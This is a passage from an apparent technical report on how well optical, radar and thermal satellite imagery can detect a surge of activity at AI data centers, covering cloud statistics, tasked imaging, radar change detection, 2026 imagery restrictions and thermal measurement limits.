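| Columbus, Ohio | Prometheus | 45% | 34% | 54% |
| Guiyang, Guizhou | Local data centers | 23% | 11% | 31% |

Each percentage is the share of time between sunrise and sunset when sunshine reached the ground. Abilene and Memphis differ by only six points over the year, but Guiyang gets a third of Abilene's share. Guiyang averages about 35 hours of sunshine in January. Horinger, on the dry steppe of northern China, has much clearer skies than Guizhou, Guiyang's province, so a single figure for Chinese sites would be of little use.

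Sunshine figures overstate the chance of a usable look, because the sun can shine on a weather station through a gap between clouds, while a satellite needs the whole site free of cloud and cloud shadow. A stricter measure is the number of clear days, when cloud covers no more than three tenths of the sky on average during daylight. Current Results' *Days of Sunshine Per Year in Texas* lists 149 such days a year for Abilene, or 41%. The chance of a clear view there probably lies between 41% and 69%, because Abilene also has 95 partly cloudy days a year, and on some of them the site will be clear when the satellite passes.

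According to NOAA's records, Phoenix has 211 clear days a year, or 58%. Washington's Dulles airport, within Northern Virginia's large cluster of data centers, has 92, or 25%.

### How many images pass the test

Sanchez, Mena and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Sentinel-2 Spatial and Temporal Coverage*, measured the result in the images themselves. They used the label that ESA's software gives to every Sentinel-2 pixel, such as vegetation, water, snow or cloud, and examined a year of images from 2018 for 8,934 sample areas, each about 2.6 kilometers across. An image passed if cloud and cloud shadow left at least half of the area free. They then counted the areas where fewer than half of the images passed:

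- Europe: 30%
- Asia: 16%
- South America: 15%
- Africa: 12%
- Australia: 5%
- North America: 3%

The test behind these numbers is lenient, though they look encouraging for someone watching an American site. An image can pass even if the data center lies under its cloudy half, and Sanchez and colleagues counted thin, high cloud as clear. The figure for Asia averages over deserts and rainforests, so an analyst cannot use it to tell how often Guizhou would be in clear view.

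The number of clear dates matters more for following a change than the total area of clear ground. Sanchez and colleagues tested this in Slovenia with a computer model that had to tell cultivated land from other land in a series of Sentinel-2 images. The model's accuracy correlated at about 0.70 with the share of mostly clear dates and 0.45 with the average share of clear ground. Recognizing fields is a different task from noticing turbines, but both depend on comparing one date with another.

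Automatic cloud labels can also be wrong at a data center. Wilson and Jetz warn that a simple brightness-based method has trouble with bright surfaces such as cities and snow, and the pale roof of a data hall is also bright. Software that mistook the roof for cloud would reject good images. It could also label a vapor plume as cloud and remove one of the few signs of activity visible in medium-resolution images. A person therefore has to check the doubtful images of an important site.

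*Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development*, a study of how well satellites can measure conditions such as poverty and farm yields, has a more demanding definition. *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (2020) counts an image only if less than 30% of it is cloudy and the camera pointed within 20 degrees of straight down. It then calculates an average for a group of places:

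Average revisit time = (number of places × 365) ÷ number of images that pass

The average time between usable images is a better guide than the operator's schedule, but it can hide long gaps. A site with 73 usable images in a year has an average revisit time of five days, even if none were taken in November, December or January. For Planet's images, the cloud limit applied to the whole image rather than to the site, so an image could fail because of clouds many kilometers from a clear site.

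Analysts can also get around cloud by blending several images into one. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training session for people who follow data center projects, offers software for blending Sentinel-2 images. Blending works well for finding out whether a forest has become a building site, but badly for a dash, because the clear parts of the picture may come from different days. An analyst who sees new equipment in a blended image still doesn't know when it arrived, and the equipment may not appear at all if some of the pixels are from before the dash.

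### The wait for a clear view

If *p* is the chance of a clear view at each pass and each pass is independent of the last, the chance of no clear view in *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With daily passes and a 40% chance, close to the share of clear days in Abilene, the chance of going a week without a clear view is:

0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028, or about 3%

At 25%, the share for Dulles, it is 0.75⁷, or about 13%.

The average wait depends on the interval between passes as well. A change that happens at a random moment waits half an interval for the first pass, and then another full interval for every cloudy one:

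Average wait = interval × (1/*p* − 1/2)

| Chance of a clear view | Roughly the case at | No clear view in a week of daily passes | Daily passes needed for a 95% chance of one clear view | Average wait, daily passes | Average wait, passes every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Phoenix | 0.2% | 4 | 1.2 days | 5.8 days |
| 40% | Abilene | 3% | 6 | 2 days | 10 days |
| 25% | Northern Virginia | 13% | 11 | 3.5 days | 17.5 days |
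| 10% | Guiyang in January | 48% | 29 | 9.5 days | 47.5 days |

The first three rows are somewhat pessimistic because they count only clear days. The row for Guiyang is probably optimistic because it uses the higher sunshine figure.

In a four-week dash, an observer in the 40% row would get about 11 usable looks from daily passes and about two from Sentinel-2. In Northern Virginia, the observer would get seven from daily passes and one or two from Sentinel-2. Even two clear images can reveal a yard full of turbines, if the second comes early enough to leave some warning time. In Guizhou in January, an observer with only Sentinel-2 would more likely than not get no clear image during the dash.

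### Why cloudy days come in runs

The calculation above treats each day's weather as independent, but a cloudy day makes cloud the next day more likely. A large storm system takes days to cross a region, and a stalled front can keep a place under cloud for a week or longer.

Suppose that 40% of days are clear over the long run, but that a cloudy day has a 75% chance of being followed by another cloudy one, where independent days would give 60%. The chance of a cloudy week is then the chance that the first day is cloudy multiplied by the chance that each of the next six is as well:

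0.6 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

That is almost four times the 3% for independent days. A run of cloudy days also lasts four days on average, up from two and a half. At the 25% site, if a cloudy day has an 85% chance of being followed by another, the chance of a cloudy week rises from 13% to 28%. The 75% and 85% figures are illustrative, and an observer would have to estimate the real ones from each site's weather records.

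Cloud that lasts for several days reduces the benefit of daily coverage in particular, because consecutive passes often meet the same weather. One slow-moving storm can block seven daily passes in a row. Sentinel-2's passes are five days apart and usually meet different weather, so each is a nearly independent chance of a clear view. PlanetScope's daily passes still give an observer a clear view much sooner than Sentinel-2 does, but not five times sooner.

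Seasonal changes produce longer cloudy stretches. In Columbus, sunshine falls from 55% of possible hours in September to 28% in December. Wilson and Jetz found that seasonal swings in cloud cover were largest in the monsoon regions of India, and that the same month can differ considerably from year to year, so past averages give only a rough forecast. An owner who wanted to keep a turbine delivery private could schedule it for the cloudy season, and would have the same forecast for the coming week as the observer.

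### Why an image in daylight misses most of the day

ESA normally turns off Sentinel-2's cameras when the satellites fly over the night side of the Earth. In December 2025 it tried leaving them on. ESA's *Sentinel-2 Night-Time Acquisitions* describes a campaign of two orbital cycles, about 20 days, over selected regions that included cities and oil and gas facilities. The old satellite, Sentinel-2A, captured gas flares in the Middle East, a wildfire in India and fishing boats off South Korea.

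ESA hopes that the next generation of Sentinel-2 will photograph some regions at night. The night-imaging trial used a lot of the satellite's energy, and a data center is a harder subject than flares and boats, which give off light. A gas turbine burns its fuel inside a casing, and cooling fans look the same in the dark whether or not they are turning. Night images might show that someone had switched on the outdoor lights of an unused building, which would be weak evidence for Case B.

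High latitudes also get little daylight in winter. On the shortest day of the year, the noon sun stands about 34 degrees above the horizon in Abilene, and a hall 20 meters high casts a shadow 29 meters long. At 60 degrees north, about the latitude of Helsinki, the sun climbs to less than 7 degrees and the same hall casts a shadow of about 170 meters. Cooling equipment on the north side of the hall is then in shadow even on a cloudless day. North of the Arctic Circle, the sun does not rise for part of the winter, and there are no usable optical looks during that time.

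PlanetScope, Sentinel-2 and Landsat all pass over in mid-morning, so combining these routine satellites lets an observer see the site on more dates but not at other times of day.

An owner who knows when the satellites pass can schedule trucks to arrive after lunch and leave before the next morning. This hides the deliveries, but a turbine left in the yard will still be visible at half past ten on the next clear day, unless the owner puts a roof over it.

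## Ordering a close-up: tasked high-resolution and radar images

An analyst who sees a new patch in a daily 3-meter image can't tell whether it is turbines or storage containers. Distinguishing them requires pixels less than a meter wide, and the satellites that provide these usually photograph a place only when a customer orders an image. Ordering one is called tasking.

The alternative to ordering an image is to use whatever is in the archives, but archived images are too infrequent to reliably catch a four-week dash. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, partly with six free high-resolution images from Google, taken between May 2024 and August 2025. The gaps between them ranged from 13 to 197 days, and the longest was long enough to hide seven consecutive four-week dashes.

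### From the order to the image

The details differ between companies, but an order generally goes through the same steps:

1. Request. The customer outlines the site, sets the dates and states the worst conditions it will accept, such as the largest share of cloud.
2. Feasibility check. The operator works out which satellites will come within range on those dates, weighs the usual weather and the orders it already has, and estimates the chance of success.
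3. Priority tier. The customer pays more to go ahead of other orders.
4. Collection window. The operator may try at any time between the agreed dates. A wide window is cheaper because the operator can fit the order around others.
5. Collection. The satellite turns toward the site as it passes, takes the image in seconds and sends it down at the next ground station.
6. Cloud check. If there is too much cloud, the operator rejects the image and tries again until the window closes.
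7. Delivery. The operator processes the image and releases it to the customer.

A customer watching for a dash should ask for the images from every attempt, including the cloudy ones, because an image that fails the cloud limit may still show the yard the customer needs to see. It should also place a standing order in advance, so that the first three steps are already done when a dash begins. Many customers buy through a reseller, which adds another party to the process. Epoch AI, for example, orders images from the American company Vantor (formerly Maxar) and from Europe's Airbus through a marketplace called SkyWatch.

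### Passing overhead is not the same as taking the picture

A satellite with 30-centimeter pixels photographs a strip of ground only about 14 kilometers wide. At an altitude of 600 kilometers it circles the Earth about 15 times a day, so photographing the whole equator strip by strip would take it more than six months:

40,075 km ÷ (15 × 14 km per day) ≈ 190 days

But the satellite can also turn sideways. Tilted by 30 degrees, it can photograph places up to about 350 kilometers on either side of its track, which puts a band 700 kilometers wide within reach:

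40,075 km ÷ (15 × 700 km per day) ≈ 4 days

Operators base their advertised revisit times on the second calculation, which fairly describes how often the satellite could photograph one chosen site. But the satellite can point in only one direction at a time, and every other customer with a site in the same band is competing for the same few minutes. Tilting the satellite also stretches the pixels, from 30 centimeters to roughly 35 by 40.

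A customer's place in the queue can matter more than the size of the fleet. Let *p* be the chance of a clear view at each pass, as before, and *q* the chance that the operator gives the pass to this order. Then:

Average wait = interval × (1/(*q* × *p*) − 1/2)

Suppose a fleet can reach the site twice a day and the sky is clear 40% of the time. A customer whose order always takes priority waits one day on average, while a customer whose order gets one pass in four waits almost five. If the operator doubled the fleet, the second customer would still wait more than two days. These estimates are somewhat low, because cloud that blocks one pass often blocks others the same day.

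Governments can pay to avoid waiting behind other customers for images. In *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026), Planet Labs, the company behind the daily PlanetScope images, announced that Germany's interior ministry had bought exclusive use of dedicated high-resolution tasking. Planet Labs puts the contract's maximum value at €25 million over five years, including software and image maps of the whole country. That is at most €5 million a year, a small sum for a state that fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

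### What the optical companies offer

The companies advertise roughly the following. The revisit figures describe opportunities at favorable latitudes, before cloud and competing orders reduce them.

| Company and satellites | Sharpest pixels | Advertised opportunities to image one site |
|---|---|---|
| Vantor, WorldView Legion | About 30 cm | Up to 15 a day |
| Airbus, Pléiades Neo | 30 cm | About one a day |
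| BlackSky, third generation | 35 cm | Up to one an hour in daylight |
| Planet, SkySat and its successor Pelican | 50 cm for SkySat, finer for Pelican | Several a day |

Delivery is fast when nothing interferes. BlackSky advertises an average of about 90 minutes, and AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) describes Planet's images as normally available to customers "almost immediately". An operator can deliver images quickly and still be slow to fill an order, because it must first wait for a clear pass. A buyer would learn more from an operator's record of how many orders it filled, how many days each took, and at which priority than from its revisit claims.

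The price of an image depends on its sharpness, area and age. The Federation of American Scientists puts prices at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. It says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, which it calls prohibitive for many researchers. The cost is much less of an obstacle for a government. At an assumed $3,000 an image, a daily close-up of one site for four weeks would cost $84,000. Doing the same for all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would cost about $8.3 million, if the satellites had enough capacity.

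### What 30-centimeter pixels show at a working site

At 30-centimeter resolution, a car is about 15 pixels long and a cooling tower's 5.5-meter fan is 18 pixels across. The fans on an air-cooled chiller, often less than a meter wide, are about three pixels across. In a satellite image of Colossus from October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, two kinds of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and gas turbines with their exhaust stacks and square air-intake filters. An analyst comparing two such images could notice one extra turbine, transformer or chiller.

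These are all signs of Case C. For Case B, the best sign in a sharp optical image is the colored smear that a turning fan leaves. Epoch AI's analysts used this sign at Horinger. The smear shows that the blades were moving when the satellite took the image, but not how fast.

Counting how many fans are turning is an unreliable way to estimate the load, because an operator with variable-speed fans saves electricity by running all of them slowly instead of a few at full speed. The air a fan moves rises in proportion to its speed, but the power it needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 80% speed moves 80% of the air for about half the power. When the load rises, the fans already turning speed up.

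This is also why a count of cooling units cannot reveal a dash in Case A. Epoch AI's cooling model, which uses such counts, is usually right to within a factor of 1.4, so if its estimate is 300 megawatts, the true figure is usually between 214 and 420. The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

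A tighter margin would not help here, because the analyst counts the same fans before and after the load rises. To tell when a site has started operating, Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images taken by drones, which a state could hardly fly over a rival's data center.

### How radar makes an image

Radar can image a site in darkness and through cloud, the two main obstacles to optical images. A synthetic aperture radar satellite points its antenna to one side and sends several thousand microwave pulses a second toward the ground. For each pulse, it records the strength of the echo and the time the echo took to return.

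The timing gives the distance, and so the position of an object across the satellite's track. How finely the radar can separate two objects depends on the range of frequencies in each pulse, called the bandwidth:

Resolution on the ground = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth × sin θ)

Here θ is the angle between the beam and the vertical at the ground. At 35 degrees, a radar with a bandwidth of 300 megahertz can distinguish objects about 87 centimeters apart, and one with a bandwidth of 1,200 megahertz can distinguish objects 22 centimeters apart.

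Sharpness along the track is harder to get. The beam from a 3-meter antenna is about 7 kilometers wide by the time it reaches a site 700 kilometers away, so a single pulse can't separate objects along that stretch of the track. The satellite therefore records echoes over several kilometers of flight. An object's echoes return at a slightly higher frequency as the satellite approaches and a slightly lower one after it passes, and a computer uses this shift to place the object along the track. The image is as sharp as one from a much longer antenna, hence the name "synthetic aperture".

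Clouds hardly affect the pulses because cloud droplets are only about a hundredth of a millimeter across, while commercial radar satellites use waves about 3 centimeters long. Very heavy rain can weaken the pulses.

Smooth asphalt reflects the radar pulse away from the satellite and looks black, while gravel scatters some of it back and looks gray. A chiller reflects microwaves in nearly the same way whether the chips it cools are idle or running at full load, so radar images don't show heat or load.

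Turning fans may be a partial exception. A radar needs a few seconds or longer to collect the echoes for a sharp image, and anything that moves in that time smears, so a turning metal fan could look different from a stopped one. That difference could help in Case B but would help little in Case A, where the fans turn both before and during the dash. This is a conjecture, since the Federation of American Scientists leaves the question of whether radar is useful at data centers to future research.

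### Comparing two radar images

The simplest comparison uses amplitude, the strength of the echo at each pixel. A new turbine on bare gravel turns a gray patch bright because its metal sides form right angles with the ground, which send the pulse straight back. When a truck leaves a parking space, the spot darkens.

Analysts can detect smaller disturbances with coherent change detection, which also uses the echo's phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. A pixel of gravel contains many stones, and its echo is the sum of their reflections. If nothing moves, the reflections add up the same way on the next visit. If a tire shifts the stones by even a centimeter or so, the sum changes, although the gravel looks just as bright. With 3-centimeter waves, moving a stone about 8 millimeters toward or away from the satellite shifts the phase of its reflection by half a cycle.

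Analysts measure the similarity of two images over a small window of neighboring pixels:

Coherence = |Σ s₁ s₂*| ÷ √(Σ |s₁|² × Σ |s₂|²)

s₁ and s₂ are a pixel's values in the first and second images, and each combines amplitude and phase. The star reverses the sign of the phase, so each term in the top of the fraction carries the phase difference between the two images. If these differences are the same across the window, the terms add up to a large sum and coherence is close to 1. If they are scrambled, the terms cancel and coherence falls toward 0.

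At the earlier estimate of 200 deliveries over four weeks, a single image would show fewer than one delivery truck on average. But tire marks accumulate, and coherent change detection can reveal them by comparing two radar images taken a few days apart. This can show that vehicles crossed an unpaved yard between the two images. It can't detect deliveries on paved roads, where trucks leave no such marks, or distinguish deliveries from construction traffic.

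The method requires the satellite to return to almost exactly the same position, since a different viewing angle alone changes the echo. Grass and trees lose coherence within days because they grow and move in the wind, and rain or snow can spoil the comparison over the whole site. Smooth asphalt returns so little signal that its coherence is always low.

Tall metal structures also distort radar images. The radar places objects by distance, and the top of a wall facing the satellite is closer to it than the bottom, so the wall appears to lean toward the satellite, an effect called layover. In the image, a hall 20 meters high, seen at 35 degrees from vertical, covers about 29 meters of ground on its near side and casts a radar shadow about 14 meters long on its far side. Owners put chillers and generators in those areas. Substations are difficult too, because glare from their many metal corners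 can hide a new object beside them. Analysts can reduce these problems by ordering images from several directions. They have the best chance of seeing new equipment in an open yard, where the extra turbines at Colossus would have been easy to detect.

### Free and commercial radar

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites do for radar roughly what Sentinel-2 does for optical images.

| System | Finest detail | Opportunities to image one site | How a customer gets images |
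|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 | About 5 by 20 m | Every 6 days on the same track, with two satellites | Free, from routine coverage |
| ICEYE (Finland) | About 25 cm | Several a day, as advertised | Paid tasking |
| Capella (United States) | About 25 to 50 cm | About one a day or better, as advertised | Paid tasking |
| Umbra (United States) | About 25 cm or finer | About one a day or better, as advertised | Paid tasking |

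The warnings about optical revisit also apply to the three radar companies, except the one about cloud. Paying customers compete for passes, and the sharpest modes cover the smallest areas. An advertised imaging opportunity may also not suit coherent change detection, which requires repeat images from the same track. A fleet in many different orbits gets much of its speed from imaging a site from different tracks. A customer should ask how often the fleet can image the site from any track and how often it can do so from the same track.

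The European Union's Copernicus program, which includes both Sentinel missions, normally publishes images within a few hours of the pass, according to AFP's account in Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit*. Sentinel-1's six-day cycle gives four or five radar images of a site in four weeks, whatever the weather. That is a large improvement in Guizhou in January, where an observer relying on Sentinel-2 would probably get no clear image. The 20 turbines from the earlier example would cover about 60 of Sentinel-1's resolution cells. But Sentinel-1 does not image every region on every pass, so the observer has to check the schedule for the site.

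Damage mapping is the best test of what analysts can do with Sentinel-1. Geiß, Andersch and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel-1 coherence loss analysis for damage assessment in conflict areas*, used it for the Gaza Strip. The investigative group Bellingcat published a damage map of Iran and the Gulf on April 7, 2026, made with a technique that MiGFlug (2026), an aviation website, identifies as the pixel-wise t-test. This compares each pixel's echoes before and after an event with its own normal variation:

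t = (average after − average before) ÷ (normal variation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images taken before and after the event. With 30 images before and one after, a faint change might score 2, which is weak evidence when a map has thousands of pixels. The same change would score almost 4 after four images, but with a six-day cycle the fourth arrives 18 days after the first. A yard full of turbines would stand out in the first image. An observer can collect the baseline images for free for years before the event.

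*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that without sharp images it is hard to identify what kind of building was hit and with what weapon. A new row of containers at a data center is a much smaller change than a destroyed building, so Sentinel-1 could show that something arrived in the yard but not what it was.

### Tip-and-cue

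Analysts combine the two kinds of satellite in a procedure called tip-and-cue. A cheap sensor that takes images often, such as PlanetScope or Sentinel-1, provides the tip, usually when software flags a place that has changed. The analyst then cues an expensive sensor by ordering a close-up of that place.

Ordering close-ups only when the software flags a change greatly reduces the number needed. If the software checked 99 sites every day and raised a false alarm on 2% of the images, it would trigger about two unnecessary close-ups a day, or 55 in four weeks, compared with 2,772 for daily close-ups of every site. This approach adds a delay, since a satellite must pass over the site in clear weather after the alert. Radar can shorten the wait under cloud if it can show the change in question.

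Tip-and-cue fails when the first sensor misses the change. If that sensor catches half of the changes, the pair can't catch more than half, however sharp the second image is. For a dash, the risk of this failure depends on which of the three cases applies. Equipment in an open yard gives a good tip. A hall that starts up gives a weak one, perhaps a plume or cars in a previously empty lot, and the fans that would confirm it are too small for the first sensor to detect. In Case A, optical and radar images give no tip, so no one orders the close-up, which would show nothing new anyway.

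An observer can close the gap for Case B by ordering close-ups on a schedule, whether or not there is a tip. One image a week at each of 99 sites comes to 396 images in four weeks, about a seventh of the number needed for daily images. Companies already sell something similar. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) advertises recurring images of data centers, with software that marks changes in activity and access. The sales page gives no error rates, and most of its examples are sites under construction, where change is easy to see.

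Tips can also come from outside the satellite system. A power company's announcement, a photograph on social media or an informant's report can justify a close-up, even when every routine image of the site looks normal.

### When companies and governments withhold images

A customer can pay for the highest priority and still not receive the image. The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026 led to the widest limits so far on commercial satellite images:

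- On March 6, Planet imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On March 11 it told customers that the delay would be 14 days and would also cover Iran and nearby allied bases, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.
- On April 4, Planet said it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely. Shakil (2026), reporting for Reuters, adds that the American government had asked all imagery providers to do so.
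- In early July, Planet reopened access to images of almost 800 sites in Iran but kept the limits on most of the Middle East, as LB.ua (2026) reported from the BBC.
- On July 13, the European Union ordered a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman. Malagis (2026) traces the order to a formal decision of the EU Council, and Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026) attributes it to an American request. The EU withdrew the decision two weeks later.
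- On November 5, the European Commission confirmed that it was restricting some Copernicus images, without naming the places. A week earlier, Bellingcat had found extra delays of about 24 hours, since March 28, for Gaza, Israel and other parts of the region, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026).

The companies first described the limits as their own choice. A Planet spokesperson said in March that no government had ordered the change, and Vantor said it decides independently when to limit who can task new images or buy old ones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. It matters little to a customer who made the decision. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with open satellite data, argues in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that the companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington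 because the American government is their main customer. Washington may soon have more control over them. Abdel-Ghani reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts.

There were earlier restrictions, including Planet's 30-day delay on images of Gaza, but Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that no one appeared to have closed off so large a region before. *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, an October 2026 notice from the image reseller Apollo Mapping, also mentions no-delivery zones outside that region, in parts of Europe and North America, and says the zones had shrunk significantly in the preceding weeks.

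A delay like this shortens the warning time by the same amount. If an owner in the Gulf brings in turbines on day 3 of a four-week dash and a satellite gets a clear image on day 5, a 14-day hold means the customer receives the image on day 19, with nine days left and the image still to be studied. A 24-hour hold would take away one day, and an indefinite hold would leave no warning at all. The Ajman data center is in one of the Gulf states that Planet's hold covered, so such holds can affect real AI sites. Companies and governments are most likely to impose limits during crises, which is also when a dash would worry other states most.

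Customers found some ways around the blackout. In a May investigation, the *Washington Post* used 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published to count at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment at American bases in the Gulf. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, notes that the newspaper checked 109 of the images against free Sentinel-2 images. The sharp images came from an interested party, but checking them against the coarser Sentinel-2 images made them credible.

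Iran bought its own Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to watch American bases, according to leaked Iranian documents obtained by the *Financial Times* and summarized in Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* (2026). China's foreign ministry denies that its commercial satellites had any part in the strikes. A government that wanted to watch American data centers could also turn to Chinese suppliers if American ones refused, but it would then depend on China.

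### Satellites that governments own

A state with its own imaging satellites does not have to wait in a company's queue or ask its permission, but little is public about the best of these satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, says it has launched more than 200 satellites for a fleet of small spacecraft meant to revisit places more often and deliver images faster. It has not published how sharp the images are, how often the fleet can photograph a given site or how long an image takes to reach an analyst. One clue to the sharpness of American spy satellite images is a picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad that President Trump posted in 2019. Outside analysts estimated that each pixel covered about 10 centimeters, which would make a chiller fan about nine pixels wide.

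China has a large fleet of government satellites called Yaogan. Chinese state media say they are used for land surveys, crop estimates and disaster relief, while Western governments regard many of them as military. Washington and Beijing can presumably each photograph a known data center more often and more sharply than a commercial customer can, but any estimate of the difference would be a guess. Better optical and radar satellites would still show no change in Case A.

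Most other states have much less satellite capability. According to Kelevitch, Turkey's Göktürk-1 has 0.7-meter pixels and can photograph a place in Turkey about every two days. Those pixels are coarser than the 50 centimeters analysts need to identify a data center's main features, and clouds can lengthen the wait for a usable image.

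## How much of a data center's heat a satellite can measure

Only thermal infrared satellite images could reveal Case A, because heat is all that changes outside. But a thermal sensor records radiation from surfaces, and fans blow almost all of a data center's heat away in warm or moist air, which the sensor can barely detect.

### Where 100 megawatts of heat goes

Suppose that a site has to get rid of 100 megawatts and that its cooling equipment warms the outside air by 10 °C. Warming a kilogram of air by one degree takes about 1,005 joules, so each second the fans have to move:

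100,000,000 W ÷ (1,005 J per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 10,000 kg of air

Carrying away that heat takes more than 8,000 cubic meters of air a second if the air warms by 10 °C. That rise is realistic, since Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air leaves such equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air.

A surface's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If 10,000 square meters of painted metal are at 37 °C (310 kelvins) and the surroundings are at 27 °C (300 kelvins), the metal radiates more than an equal area of its surroundings by:

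0.95 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (310⁴ − 300⁴) × 10,000 m² ≈ 0.6 MW

The 0.95 is the metal's emissivity, which means the metal radiates 95% as much heat as a perfect emitter at the same temperature, and 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. Even with a warm area larger than a soccer field, the satellite can measure only about 0.6% of the site's heat.

Cooling towers make a data center's heat even harder to measure because they release most of it by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so evaporating 42 kilograms a second could carry away the full 100 megawatts with little warming of the air.

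Most thermal sensors work at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometers, where clear air is nearly transparent. They can therefore measure the ground, but they barely detect the exhaust, because a gas that lets radiation through also emits very little. If the exhaust condenses into droplets, the plume becomes opaque, and the sensor records the temperature of the top of the plume instead of that of the fans beneath it.

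A satellite can still detect the equipment that the exhaust warms on its way out, such as the fan blades, the grilles and the metal around them. Together these make up the fan deck, the warm area an analyst would look for.

### How a large pixel dilutes a warm fan deck

A fan deck of 1,000 square meters might be 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. If half of the deck is open and air leaves it at 6 meters a second, the air carries away about 36 megawatts of heat, slightly more than one of Meta's 30-megawatt buildings would need to remove.

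Each thermal pixel of the Landsat 8 and 9 satellites covers 100 by 100 meters, or 10,000 square meters. The deck fills a tenth of a pixel, and the sensor averages it with the roof and gravel around it:

Rise in pixel temperature = (1,000 ÷ 10,000) × 10 °C = 1 °C

Suppose a dash raises the load by 20%, as at the example site that went from 75% to 90% utilization. If the fans keep moving the same amount of air, the exhaust goes from 10 °C to 12 °C warmer than the surroundings, and the pixel's temperature rises by another 0.2 °C.

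Thermal pixels are large because the smallest detail a telescope can separate grows with the wavelength and shrinks with the width of its opening, and thermal wavelengths are about twenty times longer than visible ones. Landsat's thermal telescope has an opening about 11 centimeters wide, so from 705 kilometers up it can separate details no smaller than roughly 86 meters. Users receive the images on a 30-meter grid, but the U.S. government's processing software interpolates those pixels from the original 100-meter ones, so they contain no finer detail.

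Landsat's published error is much larger than 0.2 °C. *Enhancements to the USGS Landsat Level 2 surface temperature and emissivity product* (Arab, Mueller and colleagues) cites a comparison of Landsat 8's surface temperatures with ground measurements. Over land, the satellite read 0.52 °C too low on average, and its errors had a spread of about 1.0 °C. Over lakes and coastal water, the figures were 0.24 °C and 0.53 °C. Other comparisons over land found it read 0.3 to 1.0 °C too high.

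An observer who compares a site with its own past can mostly ignore the steady part of the error, but not the spread. With a spread of 1.0 °C, the average of *n* images is uncertain by 1.0 ÷ √*n* °C, so reducing the uncertainty to half of the 0.2 °C signal would take 100 images. Landsat passes over a site three or four times in four weeks, and clouds will spoil some of those images.

An observer can reduce the uncertainty by comparing the fan deck with nearby ground in the same image, which cancels most of the atmosphere's effect. Arab and colleagues report sensor noise below 0.1 °C, so the difference between two pixels could be uncertain by as little as 0.14 °C. The sensor itself might then detect a signal of 0.2 °C, assuming nothing else at the site changes between passes.

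To convert the radiation a satellite measures into a temperature, the software needs the surface's emissivity, which it takes mainly from a world map based on images from 2000 to 2008, before most large AI data centers existed. The software adjusts for vegetation that has since disappeared, but it treats the remaining surface as the bare soil of that period, even if a metal roof now covers it. Arab and colleagues call wrong emissivity the temperature product's main weakness over land.

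An error in a roof's assumed emissivity stays constant, but its effect on the calculated temperature varies with humidity, because a surface that emits less also reflects more of the sky. If the assumed emissivity is wrong by 0.07, a change from dry to humid air can shift the calculated temperature by about 1 °C, five times the signal of the dash.

### Why a busier site may look no warmer

The 0.2 °C estimate assumed that the fans ran at a constant speed. Many cooling systems adjust fan speed to the load, and this can remove the signal altogether. The heat that the air carries away depends on both the flow and the warming:

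Heat = air flow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

If the load rises by 20% and the fans move 20% more air, the exhaust is no warmer than before. The site gives off more heat, but the surfaces that a satellite can measure stay at the same temperature. The exhaust can also get warmer when the load hasn't changed. On a cool evening, an operator may slow the fans by 20% to save electricity. The same heat then leaves in less air, so exhaust that was 10 °C warmer than its surroundings becomes 12.5 °C warmer.

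| What happens at the building | Change on the fan deck | Change in a 100-meter pixel |
|---|---|---|
| The building starts from cold | +10 °C | +1 °C |
| Load rises 20%, fan speed stays the same | +2 °C | +0.2 °C |
| Load rises 20%, fans move 20% more air | None | None |
| Load stays the same, fans move 20% less air | +2.5 °C | +0.25 °C |

An ordinary change in fan speed can therefore produce a larger signal than the dash. An observer who knew how the operator controls the fans could correct for this, but that information isn't available from outside the building.

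Sun and wind affect the temperature of the roof and gravel, which make up nine tenths of the pixel. If they become 0.22 °C warmer than the reference ground, the pixel warms as much as it would in the dash. Rain, dust on a pale roof or a light breeze can easily cause a difference of that size, especially at midmorning, when Landsat passes and the sun has been heating the roof for hours. Wind can still cause such differences in night images, which avoid the sun.

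### The thermal satellites in orbit

The table compares satellites whose thermal images an observer could use in late 2026. The last column gives the pixel signal from a 20% rise in load at the same 1,000-square-meter deck, assuming that fan speed stays constant and that the whole deck falls inside one pixel where it fits. The delays are rough estimates.

| Satellite | Thermal pixel | Passes over one site | Night images | Delay | Signal of a 20% rise |
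|---|---|---|---|---|---|
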